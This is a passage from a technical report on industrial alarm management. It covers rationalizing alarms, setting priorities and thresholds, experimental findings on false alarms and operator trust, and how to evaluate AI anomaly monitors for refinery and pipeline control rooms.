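6. Test the alarm and train the operators before putting it into use.
7. Repeat the tests periodically, and monitor how often the alarm sounds.
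8. Review every later change before making it, and audit the whole system from time to time.

Justifying each candidate alarm is slow. At ten minutes each, a team would have needed 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to justify Milford Haven's 2,040 alarms. This probably explains why many plants have never finished justifying theirs.

An entry can also look complete and still be wrong. At Toledo, the natural response to a high level in the fuel gas drum was to drain it, and the crew tried to. But naphtha was flowing towards the drum at more than 18,700 barrels a day, and the drain to the flare system could remove only about 9,800, according to an estimate in the CSB's report. A second drain led to the sewer, which was not a closed system. Closing the valve that fed the gas plant would have worked. A team that compared the two flows beforehand could have listed that action next to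 the alarm.

The setting has to leave enough time for the action:

setting = level at which harm begins − rate of rise × time needed

The time needed includes noticing the alarm, working out the cause, acting, and waiting for the plant to respond. The Toledo drum's reading rose by about 15 percentage points a minute, so ten minutes of warning would have required a setting 150 points below full, which is impossible. The actual setting of 10% gave about six minutes. When no setting gives enough time, the team has to put the alarm further upstream, in this case on the tower, or install an automatic cut-off.

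The instrument's reading must also be able to reach the alarm setting. Another level gauge on the same drum was calibrated for a watery solution. In the lighter naphtha, its reading stuck at about 67%, below the upper alarm's setting. It had stuck at about the same point during the 2019 overflow, so the refinery had the information it needed to correct the problem.

### Priority from consequence and time

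An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequence would be and how long the operator has to prevent it. The table shows one way to combine these two factors. The time limits are examples; each plant sets its own in its alarm philosophy.

| Time available | Minor consequence | Serious consequence | Severe consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 minutes | No alarm yet | No alarm yet | No alarm yet |
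| 10 to 30 minutes | Low | Low | Medium |
| 3 to 10 minutes | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 3 minutes | Medium | High | High, with automatic protection |

For alarm systems with three priority levels, ISA-18.2 recommends that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If a plant adds a fourth, highest level, that level should contain less than 1% of alarms. The IEC standard calls its own table of percentages an example. That seems the right way to read these figures, since downgrading alarms only to reach 5% does not help the operator.

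These shares apply to the alarms that sound, and their mix of priorities can differ greatly from the mix in the alarm database. A plant might give high priority to only 5% of its alarm points and still flood the operator with high-priority alarms if one of those points chatters. An AI monitor could do the same. Suppose a console receives 150 alarms a day, of which 5%, or seven or eight, are high priority. A single detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm each minute adds about 14 a day. If engineers make them all high priority because the faults they might indicate are serious, the high-priority share rises to about 13%, and most high-priority alarms are false.

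Even a correct priority has limited value during an alarm flood. The Toledo drum's first alarm was high priority and appeared on the screen in the matching colour, but by then the operators were receiving an alarm every nine seconds.

### Remedies for nuisance alarms and what they cost

Some alarms pass the review and still sound too often. Every usual remedy removes information as well as noise.

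| Remedy | How it works | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deadband | The alarm clears only after the reading has moved well back past the setting | If the normal level lies inside the deadband, the alarm never clears |
| On-delay | The alarm sounds only after the reading has stayed past the setting for a set time | Warning time, and all notice of short repeated excursions |
| Off-delay | The alarm clears only after the reading has stayed normal for a set time | A second excursion during the delay causes no new alarm |
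| Grouping | Several related alarms appear as one | A new problem in the group may go unnoticed |
| State-based alarming | Settings, priorities or suppression change with the state of the plant, such as startup or shutdown | The wrong alarms disappear if the system has the state wrong |
| Logical suppression | Some active alarms hide others that they make redundant | A false or misunderstood first alarm can hide a real danger |
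| Shelving | The operator hides an alarm for a limited time | The condition can get worse while the alarm is hidden |

The length of a delay should depend on the time available. A one-minute delay hardly matters when it takes 5% of a 20-minute warning, but it would have taken a sixth of the warning at the Toledo drum. Grouping alarms is safer if the group alarm sounds again whenever another alarm in the group becomes active.

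State-based alarming is attractive because most alarms on a shut-down unit are useless, but a unit's state can be hard to define. The tower that overflowed at Toledo belonged to a gas plant that staff had bypassed that morning. A rule that hid the alarms of every bypassed unit would have hidden the tower's high-level alarms while operators were sending naphtha into it. Before hiding alarms, the rule would need to check that nothing was flowing into the unit, regardless of the state someone had entered.

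The refinery's 2023 alarm policy allows automatic suppression after an upset only if the hidden alarms are irrelevant at that moment and hiding them cannot create a hazard. A program that learns from past records which alarms usually follow an upset can estimate how often an alarm was useful, but not whether hiding it could be dangerous, so a person has to decide that for each alarm. A less risky use of such predictions, suggested by Langstrand and colleagues' model of expected alarms in a nuclear control room, is to separate the expected alarms from the others and keep both visible.

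### Measuring individual alarms

ISA-18.2 sets targets for individual alarms as well as for floods. A plant should have no chattering or fleeting alarms, and should have a plan to fix any that occur. It should have fewer than five stale alarms on any day. Nobody should suppress an alarm outside the approved methods. The ten most frequent alarms should together account for less than 1% of all alarms, or 5% at most.

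If *N* different alarm points sound during a month, the ten most frequent must cause at least 10 ÷ *N* of all alarms. A plant can therefore get their share below 5% only if more than 200 different points sound. A quiet console on which 50 points sound cannot get below 20%, however good its alarms are. The measure is useful for finding the alarms that most need repair, but it is a poor target.

Counting alarms only by tag can accidentally hide how many come from a new AI monitor. The Toledo console received about 3,600 alarms in January 2022. A monitor with 14 false alarms a day would have added 434 that month. If they had all appeared under one tag, that tag would have caused 11% of the new total. If the supplier had spread them evenly over 50 tags, one for each piece of equipment, ten of those tags together would have caused only about 2%, although the operator's workload would have been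 the same. Plants should therefore count an AI monitor's alarms by detector as well as by tag.

### Three AI outputs put through the review

In this invented example, a plant's AI monitor produces three outputs. The first is a forecast that a pump bearing is wearing out, because its vibration is 1.6 mm/s below the safe running limit and rising by 0.2 mm/s each week. The second is a warning that a tank is filling faster than it is emptying. The third is an anomaly score of 0.93 for a whole unit.

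| Entry | Worn bearing | Filling tank | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | Wear | Outlet pump stopped, or outlet valve partly shut | Unknown |
| Consequence if nobody acts | The pump fails | Flammable liquid overflows | Unknown |
| Operator's action | Tell maintenance staff | Close the feed valve | "Investigate" |
| Time available | About eight weeks | 20 minutes | Unknown |
| Decision | Maintenance list | Medium-priority alarm | Not an alarm |

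The operator cannot replace the bearing, and the problem is not urgent during the shift. According to CSB's summary of ISA-18.2, an alarm can move to another system if the operator's only action is to pass on the information. The forecast should therefore go straight to the maintenance planner. The bearing could still fail suddenly before the eight weeks are up, so the pump also needs an ordinary high-vibration alarm that tells the operator to switch to the spare pump.

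The tank holds 100 cubic metres and is 60% full. Five cubic metres flow in each minute and three flow out, so

time to overflow = free space ÷ (inflow − outflow) = 40 ÷ (5 − 3) = 20 minutes

A fixed alarm at 90% would leave only five minutes. The earlier warning belongs on the list because it is tied to a specific consequence and the operator can act on it from the control room. If the operator has not closed the valve when ten minutes remain, the priority should rise to high.

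Operators also fill tanks on purpose, and a planned fill to 80% at the same rates would set off this alarm every time the level reached 60%. During a planned fill, the system could wait until eight minutes remain, at a level of 84%, so that the alarm would sound only if filling continued two minutes past the planned stop. Small errors in the flow meters would also make the estimate of the time remaining fluctuate. If the difference between the flows varied from 1.8 to 2.2 cubic metres a minute, the estimate would swing between 18 and 22 minutes and the alarm would chatter. A deadband that clears the alarm only above 25 minutes would prevent this.

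The fixed alarm at 90% should stay if it uses a separate level instrument, because the calculation fails when a flow meter is wrong. It should call for a different action, such as stopping the feed pump, because by then closing the valve has apparently not worked or nobody has tried it.

The anomaly score fails on every entry. "Investigate" is not a defined response, because an operator could write it next to any alarm in the plant. Adding the sensor that contributed most to the score would help less than it seems, because the top-ranked component was usually wrong in Fung and colleagues' tests of attacks on particular components.

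### Faults that nobody foresaw

The best argument for a general anomaly detector is that it might catch a fault no team would think to list. The review requires a likely cause for each alarm, which a team cannot supply for a fault it has not imagined. Probably nobody at Milford Haven would have listed a lightning storm followed by an outlet valve that was shut but appeared open.

But the consequence there was easy to foresee, because any column can overfill. Plants have far fewer kinds of serious consequence than causes, and a team can write entries for the consequences. An alarm for "more liquid going in than coming out, 20 minutes to overflow" works whether the cause is a stuck valve, a failed pump or a misunderstanding about which tanks are full. Liquid overfilled a vessel at Milford Haven, Texas City and Toledo, and oil went into a pipe at Marshall and did not come out at the other end.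 Mass-balance alarms would have covered all four accidents without anyone predicting the cause, although bad readings could have made them fail at Milford Haven.

One detector can also cover several causes that call for different actions. In the simulated methanol tank, low pressure might mean that the controller has failed, in which case the operator should add nitrogen by hand. If the pressure sensor is faulty instead, adding nitrogen could raise the real pressure too far. A detector that cannot separate these causes can still support an alarm if the team finds a first action that is safe for both. Stopping the pump that draws methanol out would probably be safe in both cases, but it would interrupt production. If the detector's precision were 0.2%, operators would stop the pump about 456 times for each real fault. A broad detector therefore needs much higher precision than a narrow one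 to justify the same alarm, unless its safe first action disrupts production little.

Engineers could instead split the broad detector into narrow ones, each with its own action. This makes the entries easier to write, but every new detector adds false alarms. It seems best to first identify the consequences that matter and then build a detector for each, because a team that starts with a general detector has to invent a meaning for its flags afterwards.

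Some faults will still have consequences that nobody expected. A general anomaly score may be the only early sign of such faults, which is a reason to keep the score somewhere other than the alarm list.

### Retraining changes what an alarm means

Retraining an anomaly detector may change what a score of 0.8 means, whereas a tank alarm set at 80% keeps its meaning unless someone alters the gauge or the setting. If the new training data includes a period when a valve was leaking, for example, the detector may no longer flag the leak.

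The standards require a plant to review changes to its alarms, and the IEC standard also covers monitoring alarm attributes such as settings and priorities. Software that compares the current settings with the approved ones would show no difference after the model is retrained, because the threshold would still be 0.8. So the approved record has to include the model's version, its training data and any processing of the readings before they reach the model.

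Formal approval is not enough either. The Toledo refinery put the new water gauge that misled operators through its change review procedure, but the review missed that water would now spill over at a reading of 69%, so nobody could warn them. Reviewers of a retrained model need to check how its behaviour has changed, and the total number of flags is a poor measure of that.

Suppose the old and new versions of the detector each raise 420 flags on the same 30 days of data, with 300 in common. The total is unchanged, but the new version has dropped 120 flags and added 120 others. An engineer would need 20 hours to examine all 240 differences at five minutes each. The 120 dropped flags deserve attention first, because operators will notice new false alarms but not new misses.

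The comparison should also include recordings of past upsets and the physical test cases described for Texas City, such as a closed outlet with a steady feed, because thirty ordinary days may contain no dangerous events. If the new version passes, operators need to know what has changed before it goes into use, and engineers should keep the old version ready in case they need it.

This is feasible a few times a year, but not for a model that updates itself every night. A plant could run such a model for engineers to study, but should not use its output as an alarm, because the alarm's meaning could change with each update.

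ISA has not published specific guidance on rationalizing alarms from AI detectors. *ISA18 Update* (Bassett, 2021) reported that ISA's alarm committee was planning a working group on digitalization, whose scope could include artificial intelligence. ISA (2022) then announced a narrower purpose for the working group, which was to produce a technical report on transferring data between the systems and groups that manage alarms. That report could still be useful, for example if the shared data included the model version behind each alarm. ISA lists eight technical reports among its alarm standards, none of them on AI. The closest, *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (ISA, 2012), covers adaptive and predictive alarms but predates most of the AI monitors now available.

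The IEC standard covers all alarms that reach the operator through the control system, whatever program raised them, so it already applies to many AI alarms. A monitor with its own screen may be outside that scope, even though it takes up the same operator's attention. Plants would do well to state in their alarm philosophy that every signal to the operator goes through rationalization. They will have to do some of this work without AI help, because ISA forbids users to enter its standards into AI tools.

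### Where to send flags that are not alarms

On a strict view, a flag with no defined response should not reach the operator. Defining the response is the engineers' job, and if they send the flag without one, the operator has to work it out during an upset. The rule also helps keep the other alarms useful. Stauffer blames alarm overload partly on plants that use the alarm list to communicate everything an operator might need to know.

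The objection to the strict rule is that it discards early evidence, but ISA's categories offer a way to keep that evidence. Alerts cover abnormal conditions that do not qualify as alarms, prompts call for a timely response during normal operation, such as an authorization, and notices require no timely response. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) extends these categories to people other than the operator. Fermilab's *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* similarly puts operators' needs first and gives engineers separate tools or optional display layers.

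A plant with an AI monitor could use three channels.

| Channel | What it contains | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm list | Conditions with a named action and limited time | Control-room operator | At once |
| Advisory list | Unexplained anomalies | Shift engineer | Several times a shift |
| Maintenance list | Slow wear and faulty instruments | Maintenance planner | Next working day |

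Flags sent to the advisory and maintenance lists may be forgotten, as the repair requests for the faulty level alarm at Texas City were.

Even conscientious staff are likely to leave many flags unread. Fifty detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1% a minute, raise 72 false flags a day, or 504 a week. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 42 hours, more than one person's working week. An engineer who could spare ten hours a week would check 120 and leave 384. After a month the list would hold more than 1,500 unread flags, and any real fault among them would be very hard to find. A plant should therefore base the number of flags it admits to the advisory list on how many someone has time to read.

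The maintenance list can also be too slow. A flag that reaches it at 2 a.m. on a Saturday may wait 54 hours, until 8 a.m. on Monday. That delay is fine for a bearing with eight weeks left, but nobody knows how long an unexplained anomaly can wait, so even a shift engineer who checks every few hours might be too late. An advisory list can supplement the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns, but the plant should never count it as protection against a hazard.

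Given these limits, sending the flags to a separate channel seems better than discarding them. The strict rule is right for the alarm list, where each addition distracts the operator during an emergency, but it is too strict for an engineer who has time to compare several days of data. An overview screen could also show the anomaly score as a silent trend, which the operator could consult when something already seems wrong.

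Each list needs a named owner and a deadline for every item. Managers should see how many items miss their deadlines and how often a flag led to a repair, a changed setting or a new alarm. If a detector's flags lead to none of these for several months, engineers should retune it or switch it off, unless it watches for something serious, and so rare that months without a result are normal. If the same kind of flag keeps leading to the same repair, the team knows its cause and the right action, and can put it through the review again as a possible alarm.

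## Experiments on how false alarms change people's responses

Alarm rationalization specifies in advance what an operator should do about each alarm. Whether the operator does it depends partly on how often the alarm has been false before. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly in experiments with students doing several computer tasks at once. These experiments help engineers decide how many false alarms to accept from an AI monitor and where to set its threshold.

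### Compliance and reliance

People depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance means responding when it sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well while it is silent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, trace the distinction to work by Meyer in 2001 and 2004. In Meyer's account, compliance should depend on the alarm's precision, and reliance on a similar figure for its silences:

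share of silences that are correct = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses)

If this is right, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance. An operator who no longer believes the alarm can still assume nothing is wrong when it is silent, because a detector that flags too much rarely misses anything.

In a plant, the two figures are very far apart. For the detector in the first worked example, with a false-positive rate of 1% a minute, about 0.2% of alarms are correct. When it is silent, a fault is present about once in 855,000 minutes. An operator who learns from experience will come to ignore its alarms and trust its silence. Both habits work on ordinary days, but ignoring alarms fails when a fault occurs, and trusting silence fails when the monitor itself has stopped, as FirstEnergy's alarm program had.

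### Responding to some alarms and not others

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied how people responded when 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or none.

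Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% are true, responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% of them is right only

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time

The loss is greater when few alarms are true. A person who responds to a quarter of the alarms because a quarter are true will ignore three of every four real events. Matching also takes no account of the stakes. A serious hazard can do enough damage, as with stopping a pipeline, to justify answering every alarm even if only 1% are true.

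People also respond more slowly when many alarms are false. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which most responses were quick when at least 39% of alarms were true, but most were slow when 25% were true. This loss of response after many false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in which 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm, alongside one or two other tasks. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the condition. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms, and most left a significant number unanswered when half or fewer were true. This cry-wolf effect was far smaller in the second experiment, where participants could check each alarm against the raw data, even though checking took time from another task.

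Making the check more laborious did not remove this benefit, but adding another task affected it. The experimenters had expected people to check less when they had extra work. That would be a problem in a control room, where an upset brings more alarms and more work at the same time. An AI monitor should therefore show each flag and the readings behind it on the same screen, so that operators can check it in seconds. This probably helps most on a quiet shift, and designers should not count on it during an alarm flood.

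### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and misses affect separate habits. They had 32 students use a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half contained a failure.

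One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. Two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect. In the table, d′ is a standard measure of how well the students distinguished failures from normal trials, and zero means they were guessing.

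| Alarm | True alarms, as a share of all alarms | Correct silences, as a share of all silences | Time to report a failure after a true alarm | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds, on the same trials without an alarm | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Frequent false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Frequent misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

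The students whose alarm often missed failures behaved as Meyer's account predicts. They answered true alarms as quickly as the group with the perfect alarm, but tracked the target less well, because they had to keep looking at the gauge.

False alarms made students slower to respond to the alarm and less willing to rely on its silence. Students who got false alarms took four times as long to answer a true alarm as the perfect-alarm group, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent. They seem to have kept watching the gauge during those periods, though they had no need to because the alarm never missed a real problem.

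Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once, whereas they may not notice a miss until the end of the trial, if at all. False alarms may therefore make people trust an aid less in general. They also suggest that the interruptions alone may have disrupted the tracking task, since the students with frequent false alarms heard 72 alarms and those with frequent misses heard eight. If so, merging an AI monitor's repeated flags into one would reduce the harm even if the share of true flags stayed the same.

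One unreliable alarm may also reduce operators' trust in others. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 participants monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with an automated aid of different reliability. Their data suggest that participants did not judge the two aids separately. Operators at a plant that adds a noisy AI monitor might therefore respond more slowly to the existing, reliable alarms too. This is a good reason to keep the monitor's flags visibly separate from ordinary alarms, though results from two gauges in a laboratory may not carry over to a console with thousands of alarm points.

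Not every study finds that false alarms do more harm than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied alerts about other aircraft on a cockpit display and found that alerts prone to misses did more harm than those prone to false alarms. Dixon and colleagues also treated a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad, since the student lost one trial for either. In a refinery, one missed overflow can be worse than thousands of wasted checks. The Dixon experiment is therefore better evidence of how false alarms change behaviour than of how many false alarms a plant should accept.

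### When an operator would do better without the alarm

The students who got frequent false alarms were worse at detecting failures than the group with no alarm. Those whose alarm often missed failures also scored lower than the group with no alarm, but that difference could be chance, because each group had only seven or eight students.

This is worse than a failure to benefit from the alarm. Taken alone, each of the two poor alarms had a d′ of about 1.4, by the same method of calculation. An ideal observer who combined such an alarm with the unaided students' own judgment could reach at most about

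√(3.03² + 1.4²) ≈ 3.3

assuming that the alarm and the student made their errors independently. Students who ignored the alarm completely would have stayed at 3.03. They scored 2.04 and 2.61.

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments to find the reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. Their review is usually cited for a figure of about 70%, though Wickens and Colcombe cite it for about 75%. The student experiment fits this finding, since both of its alarms were 60% reliable, which is below either figure.

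However, plants cannot apply the 70% figure directly, because reliability here means the share of all judgments that are correct. Failures were common in the experiments, but in a plant they are so rare that a broken detector that never flags anything is right more than 99.99% of the time. The detector with a precision of 0.2% is about 99% reliable. A supplier could therefore quote the 70% rule in good faith and still deliver a monitor that leaves the operator worse off. Precision and the time each check takes are much better guides.

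### Setting the threshold for the alarm and the operator together

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treat the alarm and the operator as two detectors in series. The alarm monitors the plant, and when it sounds, the operator looks at the data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and acts. Sorkin and Woods show mathematically that the two together do not perform best at the threshold designers usually choose, which is the one that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone.

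A simplified version of their argument multiplies three shares:

faults caught by the pair = faults the alarm flags × flags the operator checks × checked faults the operator recognises

With a lower threshold, the monitor raises alarms for a larger share of real problems, but it also raises more false alarms, so the operator has time to check a smaller share of all alarms.

Suppose a plant has fifty detectors, each scoring its own piece of equipment once a minute. The scores follow a bell curve during normal operation and another bell curve, centred four standard deviations higher, during a fault. The operator has two hours a day to check flags, enough for 24 checks of five minutes each. When there are more flags than that, the operator picks which ones to check at random, and recognises 90% of the real faults among them.

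| False-positive rate per minute | Faults the alarm flags | False flags a day | Flags the operator can check | Faults the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 720 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 72 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.03% | 72% | 22 | 100% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 61% | 7 | 100% | 55% |
| 0.001% | 40% | 0.7 | 100% | 36% |

If a missed fault is about 12,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and each piece of equipment has one fault a month, the top row shows the best threshold for a detector working alone. At that threshold, the detectors flag 95% of faults, but the detectors and operator together catch only 3%. Together they do best at a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, where the detectors miss more than a quarter of faults but the operator can examine every flag. An even stricter threshold brings no benefit because the operator already has time to spare.

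The best threshold therefore depends on the operator's workload, as Sorkin and Woods conclude. During an upset, the operator might have time for only a few checks, and the same calculation would favour a much stricter threshold. Automating that change would be dangerous, because real failures often happen during upsets. Having a second person help check flags at such times would be safer, because it raises the share of flags checked without raising the share of failures missed.

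The 90% in the example may also be too high. Sorkin and Woods allow for the possibility that the alarm and the operator make some of the same mistakes, which happens when both depend on the same data. An operator who checks a flag on the Texas City tower by looking at the faulty level gauge will probably reject it. Checking the flows instead would give a more independent judgment.

An experiment supports stricter thresholds. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey compared several alarm systems while participants also did a second task. One alarm had a low threshold and sounded readily. Another had a high threshold and missed more events on its own, but the people using it missed the fewest events of any group. Their attention to the alarms they received must have more than made up for the events the alarm missed.

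### Alarms with more than two levels

A likelihood alarm shows how probable a problem is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Xin Zhou, 2026) used a simulated subway security check to compare ordinary two-level alarms with advice graded as danger, warning, possible-safe or safe, at three levels of reliability. The graded levels are meant to let people answer the top level quickly and check the middle ones when they have time.

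In Zirk and colleagues' experiment, people told real events from false ones better with either a four-level alarm or a high-threshold alarm than with the low-threshold alarm. The high-threshold alarm, which had only two levels, also led to fewer misses.

The worked example suggests why extra alarm levels may add little. Suppose one of its detectors shows a red flag for signals above the threshold with a 0.01% false-positive rate, and an amber flag for weaker signals that still pass the threshold with a 1% rate. With one fault a month, about 12% of the red flags will be true, so they are worth checking. There will also be about 428 amber flags a month, of which fewer than 0.1% will be true. An operator who sensibly ignores the amber flags effectively has an ordinary alarm with a high threshold.

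The amber flags would still include more than a third of the faults the detector catches, which is a reason to send them to the engineers' advisory list rather than delete them.

People may also make poor use of probabilities they are given. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an automated aid with a d′ of 3 gave each participant a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty. Participants and the aid together performed close to the least efficient ways of combining two opinions that the study modelled. Pairs of people working together were much more efficient. Operators therefore still need evidence they can examine when an AI flag comes with a percentage.

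### False alerts that air traffic controllers did not learn to ignore

Some of the best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work, whose computers alert them when two aircraft appear likely to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records around 495 of these alerts and judged 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true ones or that these controllers responded more slowly. The companion paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), which covers five facilities, also found no link between more false alerts and more cases of aircraft getting too close.

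Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They were watching the traffic themselves, so the alert was a second check. But a refinery operator cannot see inside a column, so an anomaly flag may be the only sign of a problem.

A false conflict alert is also easy to understand. It names two aircraft, and the controller can see that their paths converge and may know that one of them is about to turn. Such an alert is wrong about the outcome but gives the controller no reason to think the software is broken. However, when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied on the alerting system more but complied with it less. Many anomaly flags present the same difficulty, since the operator often cannot see what triggered them.

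The alerts were also fairly precise. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58%, so at least 42% were true. People in Getty and colleagues' experiment still responded quickly when 39% of alerts were true, so the controllers' behaviour contradicts the laboratory results less than it first appears to. Alerts elsewhere have been far less precise. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African upper airspace as false over 11 months. Only 0.6% were true, which is much closer to what a plant could expect from an AI monitor. The American results offer little reassurance about alerts that are so rarely true.

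Low response rates are hard to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US aviation regulator, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. A controller who did not respond may have stopped listening, already dealt with the problem, or correctly judged that there was none. Plants that measure how often operators act on AI flags will face the same difficulty unless they also record which flags were true.

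### An AI adviser that explains what to do

The AI adviser in the simulated formaldehyde plant detected the fault early and gave operators much more than an anomaly flag, describing the possible consequences and listing the recovery steps, shortened to fit the situation. In Amazu and colleagues' medium-difficulty scenario, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the operator had to regulate a pump to maintain the tank's pressure. Participants with the adviser switched to the backup sooner, set the pump more accurately and had less serious outcomes than those with only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures.

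The adviser hardly helped in the alarm flood, but with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The alarm filter reduced errors in the flood, but participants who had it set the reactor's cooling less accurately than those without it, perhaps because some of the hidden alarms would have helped them.

Every scenario contained a real fault, so participants never went through weeks of false warnings that might have made them doubt the adviser. Even the experiments designed to study false alarms had a smaller share of them than a plant would. The lowest precision that Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%, 50 times the 0.2% in the worked example. A convincing test of an AI monitor would have to give operators hours of false flags before the first real fault, and would probably have to run during normal shifts.

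### How well experiments support ten alarms in ten minutes

Even true alarms take time to handle, so trust is only part of the problem. Researchers at Louisiana State University ran two experiments to test the usual limit of 10 alarms in 10 minutes. In the first, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), 39 participants handled alarms on a pipeline simulator, using a list ordered by time and a list grouped by priority.

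Strobhar and Harvey describe both experiments in *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* (Chemical Processing, 2011). Response times were the same at one, two, five and 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but significantly longer at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced the delay. Based on these results, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), a later journal article with the same title as Uhack's thesis, recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

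The experiment supports 10 as a manageable rate, but it doesn't establish the rate at which people stop coping, which could be anywhere from 11 to 19. The participants were students, and a third of their alarms were high priority, far more than the 5% ISA recommends.

For the second experiment, Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, recruited 25 working pipeline and refinery operators and gave them between 15 and 30 alarms per 10 minutes for an hour. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30. Strobhar and Harvey report that operators spent 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where unanswered alarms began to pile up. The arithmetic agrees:

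30 alarms × 26 seconds = 13 minutes of work every 10 minutes

At 15 alarms, the work took just under five of every 10 minutes. The displays may explain part of this difference, since the operators used only the time-ordered list at the lowest rate and only the grouped list at the highest. When the professionals repeated part of the first experiment, they were no faster than the students at 10 alarms in 10 minutes but about twice as fast at 20.

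Strobhar and Harvey call the industry's limits conservative, which is fair if each alarm takes 20 seconds and the operator has nothing else to do. They acknowledge that real operators also monitor the plant, adjust controls and talk to colleagues, and that an alarm rate means little without a figure for this other work. The simulator sessions were also much shorter than the alarm flood at Toledo, which lasted nearly 12 hours.

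Alarms that require diagnosis take even longer to handle. The students who diagnosed faults in Adhitya and colleagues' simulated column took 144 seconds per fault, and at that rate they could diagnose only four in 10 minutes. The limit of 10 is therefore reasonable for familiar alarms with a known response, but too high for a run of unfamiliar ones.

A limit on an AI monitor would be more useful if it were set in minutes of work rather than number of flags. A flag that takes five minutes to check uses as much of the operator's time as about 15 ordinary alarms did in the simulator. Two such flags in 10 minutes would leave no time for anything else, although a count of two alarms in that period is manageable under EEMUA's guidance.

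## AI anomaly detectors on industrial test systems and in operators' accounts

To limit how much checking an AI monitor creates for operators, engineers first need to know how many flags it will raise. Researchers usually test detectors on recordings from small experimental plants and publish scores that don't include this number. Engineers can sometimes calculate it from the published counts, and it is often much worse than they would expect from the score.

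### Eleven days at a small water treatment plant

Many of these tests use the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down, six-stage plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to *SRLR* (2025), the SWaT dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. About 12% of the 449,919 samples from those four days were recorded during an attack.

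The plant's own operators staged the attacks. Fung and colleagues describe how the operators replaced the value of one or more sensors or actuators for a fixed time, let the plant react, and labelled the start and end of each attack and the components they had manipulated. In one attack, they raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. Few working plants have such exact records of when each fault began. But most manipulations in public recordings of this kind are large and hold one value constant, so they are probably easier to detect than a slow leak.

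Researchers don't agree on the number of attacks. Fung and colleagues count 32. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) counts 36, or 35 after merging adjacent ones, and a University of Bristol study described in *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* (Communications of the ACM) counts 41. A detector that caught 32 attacks would have a detection rate of 100% by the lowest count and 78% by the highest.

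Fung and colleagues trained neural networks on 80% of the normal data from SWaT and held back the rest. Each network predicted the plant's next state from the previous 50 seconds. They set the threshold so that only 0.05% of the held-back normal moments exceeded it. With one decision a second, this allows about 22 flagged seconds in a 12-hour shift if the plant keeps behaving as it did in the training data.

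### One flagged second, credit for a whole attack

Most papers summarise a detector's performance as an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of attacked moments that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. Many researchers apply point adjustment, a rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, before calculating the score. If the detector flags any moment during an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as flagged.

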